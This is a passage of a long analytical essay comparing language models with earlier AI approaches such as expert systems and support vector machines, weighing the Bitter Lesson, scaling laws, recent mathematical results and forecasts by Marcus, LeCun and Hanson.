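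Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued from this kind of history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, and by a large margin. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Later the program stops improving, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which applies far more computation to search or learning.

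Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. Suppose the price halves every two years, and built-in knowledge lets a program do its job with a tenth of the computation. In less than seven years, a program without that knowledge could do the job for what the first program originally cost.

His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning by playing against themselves.

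### How well the rule fits

In research, expert systems fit Sutton's account. Speech recognition programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical programs in the 1970s, and IBM's group continued to work on statistical methods. Cyc, which Sutton does not mention, is an even clearer case. Its staff entered knowledge by hand for decades, and the language models that read better than Cyc learned theirs from text.

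The rule explains less about why companies dropped their expert systems. Losing to a method that used more computation was not among the main causes in Gill's survey.

Sutton's account is harder to apply to SVMs, because an SVM is itself a general learning method. At Bell Labs, the SVM used no knowledge of images and lost to a convolutional network that had human knowledge built in, so the contest was not simply between human knowledge and learning. Sutton's account does fit the hand-designed features, such as SIFT, that vision researchers fed to their SVMs before 2012. It also fits the fact that SVMs took more computation to train as the amount of data grew.

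The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related objection in *A Better Lesson*, published within a week of Sutton's essay. He argued that deep learning moves human work elsewhere without removing it. People designed convolution, choose a network for each problem, and put what they want it to learn into its labels. Brooks's example was a self-driving car network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person knows that stop signs are red, but the color a camera records changes with the light, and the network had not learned to allow for that from tens of millions of training images. Brooks regarded collecting more images to fix this as just another way of building knowledge in.

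KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) groups Brooks with the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson because both argued that Sutton's own examples depended on human ingenuity. Even a program that searches for a good network design chooses among components that people invented.

Brooks and Whiteson are right that people still do a great deal of the work, but it matters how often they have to do it. Convolution was invented once and has helped with every kind of image since, while XCON's developers had to revisit lists of exceptions whenever Digital released a new computer. The knowledge that lasted was general enough to apply to a whole class of problems, and training supplied the details.

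Brooks also objected that training was becoming too expensive for universities, that chips were improving more slowly, and that a self-driving car's computers used 2,500 watts compared with a brain's 20. He was right about universities. Senator notes that the infrastructure large models require has drawn researchers into industry. But Brooks's claim that this was not a sustainable way to make progress looks much weaker after seven years of progress.

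Later evidence mostly supports Sutton, within limits. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites an analysis of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found that the field had followed his principles closely. The analysis cannot show what the alternatives would have achieved with the same money. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning but asks for which problems. Sutton's examples are all problems with a clear measure of success and plenty of data or practice games.

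### Do language models fit Sutton's rule?

Sutton is not sure that *The Bitter Lesson* is a reason to build larger language models, though many people cite it as one. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that language models use massive computation, but said that they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. The text they learn from records what people said and did. A program that learns from experience instead tries something, sees what happens and adjusts, so it has its own evidence of whether it was right.

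Patel replied that a model trained on text could be the starting point for learning from experience, because it would get some answers right and could then improve through rewards. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge is never bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice. He suggested that people get locked into it, but said he was speculating.

They also disagreed about whether language models have goals. Patel pointed to a model that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but thought mathematics was different from the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions.

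This leaves the first trait in the table disputed. Nobody writes rules or picks features for a language model, so the bottleneck that limited expert systems and SVMs is gone. But people did write the text that the model learns from, and Sutton asks what happens when the supply runs out. No equivalent question arose when AlexNet outperformed hand-designed features. Training with rewards has already reduced the dependence on human text in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

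### What one more skill costs

In the older approaches, people had to do more work for each new skill. XCON, for example, needed about 50 new rules just to handle incomplete orders in a second way. An SVM trained to read digits can't sort news stories, so someone has to gather and label new examples and often choose new features as well.

A person can often give a language model a new task by describing it. For example, in May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved an 80-year-old problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model was general-purpose and had no special training in mathematics or procedure for searching through proofs.

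OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, reports that an internal version of the company's next model, Astra, obtained new results on ten open problems in fields as far apart as group theory and cryptography. The text it generated to find them would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's usual rates, or $200 per problem. The model then wrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

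On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another internal model with results on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Mathematicians had not solved these problems, and a specialist who made progress on one in eleven, across all of mathematics, would be unprecedented. Anthropic and Google have also reported mathematical advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

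The $200 does not include the enormous cost of training the model. Counting the total cost of a method, as Brooks advised, favors language models more than one might expect, because the training cost is shared among all the tasks a model can do, whereas the cost of writing MYCIN's rules had to be justified by their use on infections alone.

### Breadth

Senator gives one reason expert systems often made little difference even when they worked. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that solved it completely would save the doctor little time. A language model can also summarize the patient's history, draft the letter to another hospital and answer a question about insurance. It does some of these tasks better than others, but nobody has to build a separate system for each.

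METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete, rating each task by how long it would take a skilled person. In January 2026 the best model on METR's tests succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, expected this to rise to 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been too low.

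That figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the model could already do most of the tasks in the test. Builders of expert systems rarely had this problem, because they could usually go slightly outside their program's domain to find a case it could not handle.

### More computation and more data

A faster computer would have let XCON produce the same plan sooner, but it would not have given XCON any new rules. SVMs benefited from more data, but the computation needed to train them grew much faster than the amount of data.

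For neural networks, researchers have found regularities called scaling laws. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a network's error at the end of training follows a power law in the amount of computation, data or parameters. A simple version for computation is

error = E + a / Cᵇ

Here C is the computation used in training, and the error measures how badly the model predicts text. E is the part of the error that no amount of computation removes. Researchers estimate E, a and b from smaller training runs.

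Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the computation then reduces the removable part of the error by about 11%, because 10^0.05 is about 1.12. Halving that part takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. But the gains are predictable over many orders of magnitude, so a company can estimate the result of a large training run before paying for it. Neither expert systems nor SVMs allowed predictions like this. Still, the formula does not predict which new skills a lower error will bring.

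Improving models through computation alone is expensive, so better methods matter a great deal, and AI now helps to find them. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying how much AI helps. Its staff examined internal data on test scores, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates, which compare the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

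| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On the main estimate, the pace without that help would then have been only about 1.2 times the old one. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

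This evidence has a serious gap because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than usual. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to trust it. Much of the public evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so the pace could be slower in messier work.

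Lenat had hoped for something similar from Eurisko and then from Cyc, but neither program got that far. METR, an outside group, has now measured an AI company's models speeding up the work on their successors. Even a speedup near the bottom of METR's range would be something that neither expert systems nor support vector machines ever achieved.

### Failures that still look like brittleness

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that are superhuman at some things and fail at very simple ones. Models that solve research problems in mathematics have also ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and models that can use hundreds of languages have made mistakes when word order changed. The arithmetic error became famous with 2024 models and is weak evidence about those of late 2026, because particular failures of this kind tend to disappear within a year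 or two.

Other weaknesses on Nguyen's list have lasted longer. Language models still invent facts and sometimes ignore instructions, and people can trick them into bypassing their safety training. Image classifiers have been much more likely to recognize a cow on grass than on a beach, because most cows in the training pictures stood on grass. The SVM that sorted toys had a similar weakness, since it matched images by their cluttered backgrounds.

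More fundamentally, nobody can reliably tell beforehand whether a new case is too different from the training data. In one respect this is worse than the brittleness of expert systems. A hospital could have prevented many of MYCIN's errors by telling its physicians to use it only for blood infections and meningitis. No comparable instruction exists for a language model, because its failures are scattered among its successes.

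Checking the results is the main protection. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts one day after releasing them in October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Three out of 722 is a low rate. A computer can also check a proof written in Lean, but no such test exists for a business plan or a diagnosis.

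Language models also share the older systems' difficulty with learning while in use. Senator lists the inability to learn among the reasons people came to see expert systems as a failure. A language model can use the text it is given, such as a company's manual or the earlier part of a conversation, but this does not change its parameters. According to Nguyen, current systems cannot yet keep learning over long periods without expensive retraining. Upkeep is still much easier than it was for XCON, because one new version of a model updates all its skills at once.

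### Theory and rivals

Theory was a poor guide to which approach would last. Expert systems had little theory behind them. SVMs had the best theory of the three approaches, but they lost to neural networks that nobody could explain.

Nguyen thinks language models are still in the same position as those networks. Scaling laws and the theory of very wide networks allow some predictions, but progress comes mostly from trying things and measuring the results, which has led critics to call the field "alchemy". The history of SVMs shows that this doesn't make the approach a dead end. The practical drawback is that, without a theory of when a model will fail, people have to discover its failures by using it.

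In both older cases, researchers were already developing the successor while the earlier method led. IBM researchers were predicting words from statistics in the 1970s, when Stanford was building MYCIN, and LeCun's networks read digits a few doors from Vapnik's office. One candidate to succeed language models is Sutton's proposal of learning from experience. This approach has a long record in games such as Go, but no system trained from experience alone handles nearly as wide a range of tasks as language models do. Convolutional networks, by contrast, could be compared with SVMs on the same digits, and were ahead by 2007.

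The boundary between these rivals is also less clear than it was for SVMs. Companies already train language models with rewards after training them on text, so learning from experience may become a larger part of the present approach. Whether language models would then count as overtaken depends partly on whether people still call the resulting systems language models.

### Who claims generality

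Few people in the 1980s claimed that expert systems would become generally intelligent, and no leading SVM researcher is known for making that claim about SVMs. The claim is common for language models, and well-informed people disagree about it. Nguyen cites a study in which Microsoft researchers thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Hinton believes that language models understand language as people do. LeCun has said that current AI systems are not as smart as a house cat.

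Nguyen attributes much of this disagreement to the word "intelligence". Someone impressed by what a model can do and someone who cares how little data a child needs are judging different things. This is true, but it does not settle the dispute, because LeCun also makes the testable prediction that such systems cannot plan or reason well.

Companies have made exaggerated claims too. eWeek reports that OpenAI faced a backlash in October 2025, after some of its researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by an earlier model, GPT-5. Seven months later, the company announced a real breakthrough. An exaggerated claim about a method is much stronger evidence about the people promoting it than about what the method will eventually do.

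### Senator's comparison of the two booms

Senator made the most direct comparison of expert systems and language models in a paper for the 2026 conference of the AAAI, whose 1984 panel discussed an "AI winter". He asks how the boom might end and leaves aside whether language models can reason or will achieve AGI. His evidence includes a count of paper titles at the same conference in both periods.

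| Year | Titles with "expert" or "expert system" | Year | Titles with "large language model" or "LLM" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8 | 2022 | 1 |
| 1982 | 9 | 2023 | 2 |
| 1983 | 6 | 2024 | 72 |
| 1984 | 2 | 2025 | 264 |

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the conference was much smaller in the 1980s and many papers about expert systems did not use the term in their titles. In 1983, for instance, only six of the 19 applications in the expert systems category had "expert" in the title.

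Senator's figures for a related conference, which accepted only applications already in use, allow a fairer comparison. The word "expert" was in 6 of 30 titles in 1989 and 8 of 21 in 1991. In 2025, 4 of the 9 papers on applications in use mentioned LLMs in their titles. By this measure language models had a slightly larger share than expert systems had at their height, although nine papers is a very small sample. "Expert" still appeared in 4 of 18 titles in 1996, long after it had disappeared from titles at the research conference, so researchers moved on well before users did.

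Senator sees several similarities between expert systems and generative AI. Both capture human knowledge, both dominated research and business for a time, and both relied on special hardware. He also cites an MIT finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one-third survival rate of early expert systems, because pilots are experiments and companies abandon most experiments.

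The differences he lists are at least as important. People wrote and checked the knowledge in an expert system, and anyone could read the rules. A language model's knowledge comes from the internet, may be wrong, and is spread over billions of parameters that people can hardly interpret, but there is far more of it. Lisp machines came from small companies that sold mainly to research laboratories. AI chips now come from some of the richest companies in the world and work with a customer's other computers. Symbolics failed when ordinary computers caught up with its Lisp machines, and that would be harder to repeat with AI chips.

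Investment is also much larger now. Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. The later figure covers all of AI, and prices roughly tripled in between, but the difference remains very large.

Revenue has grown quickly as well. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of eightfold, mainly because of Anthropic. But sales of expert systems also roughly doubled every year from 1981 to 1985, and that market still collapsed, so rapid growth is a poor guide to how long a boom will last. The revenue does show that customers find language models useful now, on a scale that expert systems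 never reached.

Senator describes three ways a boom can end:

- Disillusionment: the technology cannot meet inflated expectations, and money for research and business dries up. He thinks this happened to expert systems.
- Realism: the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do, and it becomes one component of larger systems.
- Explosion: the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

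He hopes for realism and considers it by far the most likely. He does not rule out larger models reaching AGI, but wrote that the release of GPT-5 in 2025 had made people more sceptical. He wrote this before the mathematical results and METR's findings of 2026, which are evidence for explosion. He also warned that competing companies might deploy systems they did not understand, causing a disaster that would bring heavy regulation and end funding.

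One of these endings can follow another. The internet, Senator's example of explosion, went through a crash after the hype of the late 1990s and still transformed the world. Investors in AI could likewise lose a lot of money on an approach that later reaches general intelligence.

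## The argument that the current approach will be overtaken too

Senator compares the two booms to ask how the present one might end. Other writers go further and treat the fate of earlier approaches as a reason to expect the present one to fall short. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and the economist Robin Hanson are among the best known, but their claims differ more than people who quote them tend to notice.

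### Marcus, LeCun and Hanson

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized neural networks, wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that AI had "flitted from fad to fad". He listed expert systems, Bayesian networks, support vector machines, IBM's Watson program (which the company pitched as a revolution in medicine and later sold for parts) and, last, deep learning.

The list takes up only a few sentences of a long essay, and most of Marcus's case rests on other evidence. He and a colleague had given GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, a story about someone who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus also pointed out that scaling laws are only observations, which may stop holding, and that they measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands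 them. He thought that returns might already be diminishing. He wanted to keep neural networks but combine them with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules and logic that Cyc and most ordinary software use.

LeCun's version starts in the 1950s. While he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he debated Adam Brown, a physicist who works on AI at Google. The recording is Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*. An automated summary, Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, lists three generations of hype about imminent human-level AI, all of them wrong according to LeCun:

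- the General Problem Solver (an early program that searched for steps leading to a goal) and perceptrons in the 1950s
- expert systems and the revival of neural networks in the 1980s
- language models now

Counting language models among the failures assumes the argument's conclusion. LeCun made a more careful historical point in a lecture at Brown University on April 1, 2026. He said that human-level AI is "almost certainly much harder than we think", because for the past 70 years it has always turned out harder than expected (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). This argument is about researchers' estimates and would hold whatever method they were using.

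The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026) describes a slide in which LeCun told anyone interested in human-level AI, in red capitals, not to work on LLMs. But he also said there was no question that machines would eventually surpass people in every domain. LeCun has a stake in the dispute, since AMI Labs, the start-up he chairs, has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative.

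Hanson took part in the 1980s boom. He recalls in *This Time Isn't Different* that around 1983 he read an article by Doug Lenat and left a physics doctorate in Chicago for an AI job at Lockheed. By about 1986 he was disillusioned enough to write a parable in which a prospector finds a gold nugget in the hills and the king pays for a "gold center" full of PhDs. The PhDs drive bulldozers around a field they chose for being flat and close to the freeway, find nothing, and then bury polished gold bars in sand hills near the castle to demonstrate their tools. The king eventually cuts off the money, but a postscript adds that there really was gold in the hills.

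Hanson later concluded that such booms had come every few decades for centuries, each with warnings that machines would soon put everyone out of work. He expects machines to replace workers slowly instead. Suppose machines' capability has to double 40 times before they can do every job, and the jobs are spread evenly across those doublings. If capability doubles every two years, machines take over one-fortieth of the jobs every two years, however impressive each doubling looks.

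He applied this view to deep learning in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, on Overcoming Bias. He compared deep learning to an invention that improves only the very largest pipes, when most of the value of pipes is in small ones. An expert had told him that most firms that wanted advanced AI really needed simple statistics on cleaned-up data. He wrote that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it depended on hopes of remaking the world economy within two decades. This forecast is about money and jobs, and has little bearing on whether neural networks can reach general intelligence.

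### How their forecasts have fared

Hanson's bust did not come soon. He also bet that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and he lost, according to the Metaculus forecasting page *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020). A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a wager between two other people, cites a CNBC figure of $13.1 billion for OpenAI's revenue in 2025. The comparison with pipes failed because language models turned out to be useful for many small jobs, and people don't need to be specialists to use them.

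Hanson's view of employment has held up better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a study of Denmark that found minimal economic effects through early 2024. That evidence is old for this field, but there have been no job losses since then on the scale of the forecasts he was criticizing.

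Marcus was wrong to suspect in 2022 that scaling was running out. By 2026, language models were solving open problems in mathematics. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also wrote that people had lost faith in scaling as a route to AGI, which does not describe 2026 well.

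At the end of 2024, Marcus set ten challenges in a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI could do by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero". That seems too low. One challenge was to convert proofs from ordinary mathematical prose into a form a computer can check. A month before Marcus's article, OpenAI had reported that its model had done this for its own results on ten open problems. Marcus had asked for arbitrary proofs from the literature, so he can reasonably say the challenge is still open, but not that AI has made almost no progress on it.

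By November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus was writing mainly about price wars and missing profits, a concern he had raised since 2023. He allowed that the models might be improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He may be right about the investments, but the technology could outlast their failure, just as trains kept running after many railway companies went bankrupt.

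LeCun's statements about the physical world have held up best. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that no robot could yet do a new task without training and no car could drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in hours (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026, a Chinese news report). According to the summary of his debate with Brown, he also said that progress in language models was saturating. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is strong evidence against that.

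| Forecaster | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | The deep learning boom must soon bust | Wrong |
| Hanson | GPT models earn under $1 billion before 2025 | Wrong |
| Hanson | Machines displace jobs slowly and steadily | Right so far |
| Marcus | Scaling may already be near its limits (2022) | Wrong |
| Marcus | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Undecided |
| LeCun | Progress in language models is saturating | Wrong |
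| LeCun | Language models won't give us household robots | Right so far |

Optimists have made bad forecasts as well. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. In 2022 Marcus noted that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

Recent forecasts, however, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. LeCun's point that AI is always harder than people think therefore fits the 1960s better than the past two years.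 But Todd scored short-term forecasts, and progress could be fast for years and still stop short of general intelligence.

### The argument as premises

Few people spell the historical argument out. A fair version is:

1. Researchers believed that each past leading approach was enough to reach general intelligence.
2. All of those approaches fell short.
3. The present approach resembles them in the ways that matter.
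4. So the present approach will probably fall short too.

The first premise is weak for SVMs, because no leading SVM researcher is known to have believed that they would lead to human-level AI. Expert systems are a mixed case. Lenat and Feigenbaum believed something close to this about them, but Muehlhauser's review of old forecasts suggests that the two were unusual. Since hardly anyone had this hope for SVMs, their history is almost no evidence of how reliable such hopes are. LeCun's list suits the argument better than Marcus's, because confident forecasts of human-level AI were common in the 1950s and 1960s.

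The second premise is true, but partly by definition. A past leading approach is one that no longer leads, so every such approach has been overtaken. If any of them had reached general intelligence, nobody would be having this argument. We therefore learn very little from the fact that they all failed.

The failures are also hard to count because neural networks appear twice on LeCun's list, as perceptrons in the 1950s and again in the 1980s. Language models are neural networks too, and LeCun considered AlexNet the same thing as his models of the 1980s. If neural networks are a single approach, the list contains fewer failures, and one of them disappointed people for decades before succeeding at much of what they had hoped for.

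Even with an agreed list, the sample is tiny. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much it could show. If every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and nothing else is known about it, then after n failures and no successes the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

1 / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next approach succeeds is 1/2 when none have been tried. It falls to 1/4 after the failures of expert systems and SVMs, and to 1/6 after those of the four methods that Marcus lists before deep learning. So the argument has some force for a person who knows nothing about how the methods work, but anyone forecasting AI should know something about that.

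A different assumption reverses the effect. Suppose someone has ten keys and thinks there is a 50% chance that one of them opens a door, so each key has a 5% chance. After two keys fail, the chance that none of the ten works rises from 50% to about 56%, but the chance that the third key works also rises, from 5% to about 5.6%, because fewer keys remain. In the first calculation, a failure is evidence that the whole task is hard, whereas here it mostly eliminates a wrong answer. We can't tell from history alone which calculation is closer to the truth for AI.

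Every approach that solves a hard problem comes after others that did not, so predicting failure from past failures is right only until an approach succeeds. In 2015, someone could have pointed to decades of Go programs that had fallen short of the best human players and concluded that the next one would too. The same argument could have been made about image recognition in 2011.

The argument therefore depends on its third premise. Expert systems and SVMs fell short of generality because each new skill required more work. People could see this at the time without a theory of history; they knew that a program built to read digits would not start writing letters. Language models have mostly escaped that limit, but they do share the sudden failures, which matter. The resemblance between the two investment booms matters much less, because investors can overrate or underrate a method.

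### Laudan's list of successful false theories

Philosophers of science have argued about a very similar inference since the 1980s. Scientific realists hold that the success of our best theories is a good reason to think they are at least roughly true, because their success would otherwise be a miracle. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan replied with a list of once-successful theories that scientists now reject. They included the theories of phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release; caloric, a fluid that was supposed to be heat; and the ether, which was supposed to carry light. Laudan suggested that there were half a dozen such theories for every successful one we still accept. Many people conclude that today's successful theories are probably false too, an inference called the pessimistic induction.

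One reply is that the list is not a fair sample. William Harvey's 1628 account of the circulation of the blood is still accepted, so people don't usually think of it as a past theory. A list of past theories therefore consists mainly of discarded ones, and so does a list of past AI approaches.

Peter Lewis made a subtler objection in 2001. Suppose, for illustration, that scientists have 1,000 theories, of which 50 are true, and that all the true theories succeed, as do 10% of the false ones. Then 50 true theories and 95 false ones succeed. Most successful theories are false, as Laudan said, but success still raises a theory's chance of being true from 5% to 34%. If scientists later have 1,000 theories of which 500 are true, and the success rates stay the same, 500 true theories and only 50 false ones will succeed.

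So an AI method's early promise can still be evidence that it will work, even though many promising methods have failed. To weigh that evidence, we need some idea of how many of the methods people try could ever work, and nobody has a good estimate.

Marc Lange pointed out in 2002 that a field that often replaces its theories can supply most of the items on such a list. AI has often replaced its main approach. Two quick changes of fashion in the 1990s add two more entries to Marcus's list but give us no more evidence about deep learning.

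Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that at least 80% of all scientific work was done after 1950, and that scientists have abandoned hardly any of their most successful theories since then. The corresponding claim about AI would be that language models have passed far more and far harder tests than any earlier approach. That is true, but deep learning has led only since 2012, so it has had much less time to be overturned than the theories Fahrbach had in mind.

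Other realists accept that theories get replaced but argue that their best parts survive. Physicists dropped the ether but kept Augustin Fresnel's equations for light. Something similar happened in AI when Girshick's group put SVMs at the end of a neural network, and when companies moved rules into tax software. LeCun's proposed alternative to language models is also a deep neural network. If it overtook them, most of what people now know about training such networks would still be useful.

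Laudan's examples work best against the simpler claim that success proves truth. Similarly, MYCIN and XCON refute the claim that a program that matches specialists at one hard job must be close to general intelligence. A language model's medal in mathematics would therefore prove little by itself. The range of other things the same model can do is better evidence, and no earlier approach had a comparable range.

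### LeCun's case for world models

Critics who can identify something language models can't do, and explain why, don't need a list of past failures. Bengio and LeCun made this kind of case against kernels in 2007, and it largely proved right. LeCun now makes the same kind of case against language models. He argues that they lack a world model, which would predict the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action.

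His preferred design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), makes that prediction in an abstract form. One network, the encoder E, turns a camera image x into a short list of numbers describing the scene. Another, the predictor P, takes that list and an action a, and predicts the list for the next image y. In a simple version, training minimizes

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder could give every image the same description, which would make the prediction perfectly accurate but useless, so designers have to add a safeguard against this. If the safeguard works, the description can leave out whatever is unpredictable or irrelevant, such as the exact pattern of foam in a sink.

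A robot loading a dishwasher could then predict where several sequences of movements would leave the plates, and carry out the best one. LeCun would also add "guardrail" objectives, such as a heavy penalty for any plan predicted to hurt someone. He says current AI agents mostly act without being able to predict the results.

In LeCun's view, language models can't simply do the same with video because of how they predict. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, which is few enough to give each one a probability. But a gray video frame with a million pixels and 256 shades has 256^1,000,000 possible versions, too many for any program to list a probability for each. According to The Decoder, LeCun said that attempts to predict video pixel by pixel had failed for 20 years.

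LeCun also compares the amount of data that language models and children learn from. A large language model trains on some 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. The Decoder reports his estimate that a four-year-old has taken in a similar amount of data, about 10^14 bytes, through the eyes. (The article gives a rate of 20 megabytes a second, which would make the total about ten times larger.) The child understands gravity within months, without having read anything. LeCun concludes that text is too poor a source, and IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he still held that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence.

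Most of these arguments have good replies. People born blind get no data through their eyes and are no less intelligent, so intelligence can't depend on the number of bytes a person takes in. The leading models are no longer trained on text alone. Video generators now make realistic clips without listing every possible frame, although the clips may still get the physics wrong. On efficiency, Brown replied that chess programs become superhuman even though they play far more games than any person.

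Brown also compared predicting the next word to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale produced complicated results. As evidence, he cited models that solved Olympiad problems they had never seen and had developed internal circuits for mathematics that nobody programmed. A model might likewise learn to predict the consequences of actions because doing so helps it predict text. Agents now complete software tasks long enough to suggest that they can predict these consequences, at least in code. But agents get quick and exact feedback on code, which they wouldn't get in a kitchen.

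LeCun accepts that language models are good at programming and mathematics, but says this is because those subjects consist of predictable sequences. The dispute is partly about definitions. If general intelligence covers only intellectual work, a system could have it and still be unable to load a dishwasher. LeCun told the audience at Brown that intelligence is the ability to do new tasks and solve new problems without prior training, and that LLMs lack it. The model that resolved Erdős's problem about points one unit apart is hard to reconcile with that claim.

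LeCun's alternative is also unproven. AMI Labs' world models are at an early stage. A robot cleaning a house must break that goal into rooms, then objects, then movements, and LeCun says nobody knows how to do this kind of hierarchical planning, which he calls the big secret of AI. World models do not yet lead language models the way convolutional networks led SVMs in 2007, except perhaps in robotics, where neither world models nor language models work well enough.

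### Mistakes that add up

LeCun has often shown a short calculation in his talks. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal error, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. If language models worked this way, they could not write long proofs.

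Language models do write long proofs, so one of the assumptions must be wrong, probably the one that a model can't recover from a mistake. A model can notice a contradiction, go back and try something else. It can also run a program or a proof checker that finds its mistakes. Its success then depends on whether it catches errors faster than it makes them, which the formula doesn't take into account.

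Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) reports another of LeCun's objections, that language models use a fixed amount of computation for every response, however hard the question. Each token does take roughly the same amount, but models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and they can write more of it for harder problems.

A weakness of this reply is that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from giving them more time to think, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. A company can go from seconds of thinking to hours only once before it runs short of chips, so analysts expected progress to slow afterwards. The argument was sensible. METR's figures for 2026 suggest that other improvements have more than made up for this limit so far, but nobody has shown that they will continue to.

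### Learning on the job

The objection that language models can't learn continually is harder to dismiss. In a 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No notes would be good enough to teach that student to play. A language model starts each new conversation in a similar position. A human employee is much more valuable after six months, mainly from having learned many small things that nobody writes down.

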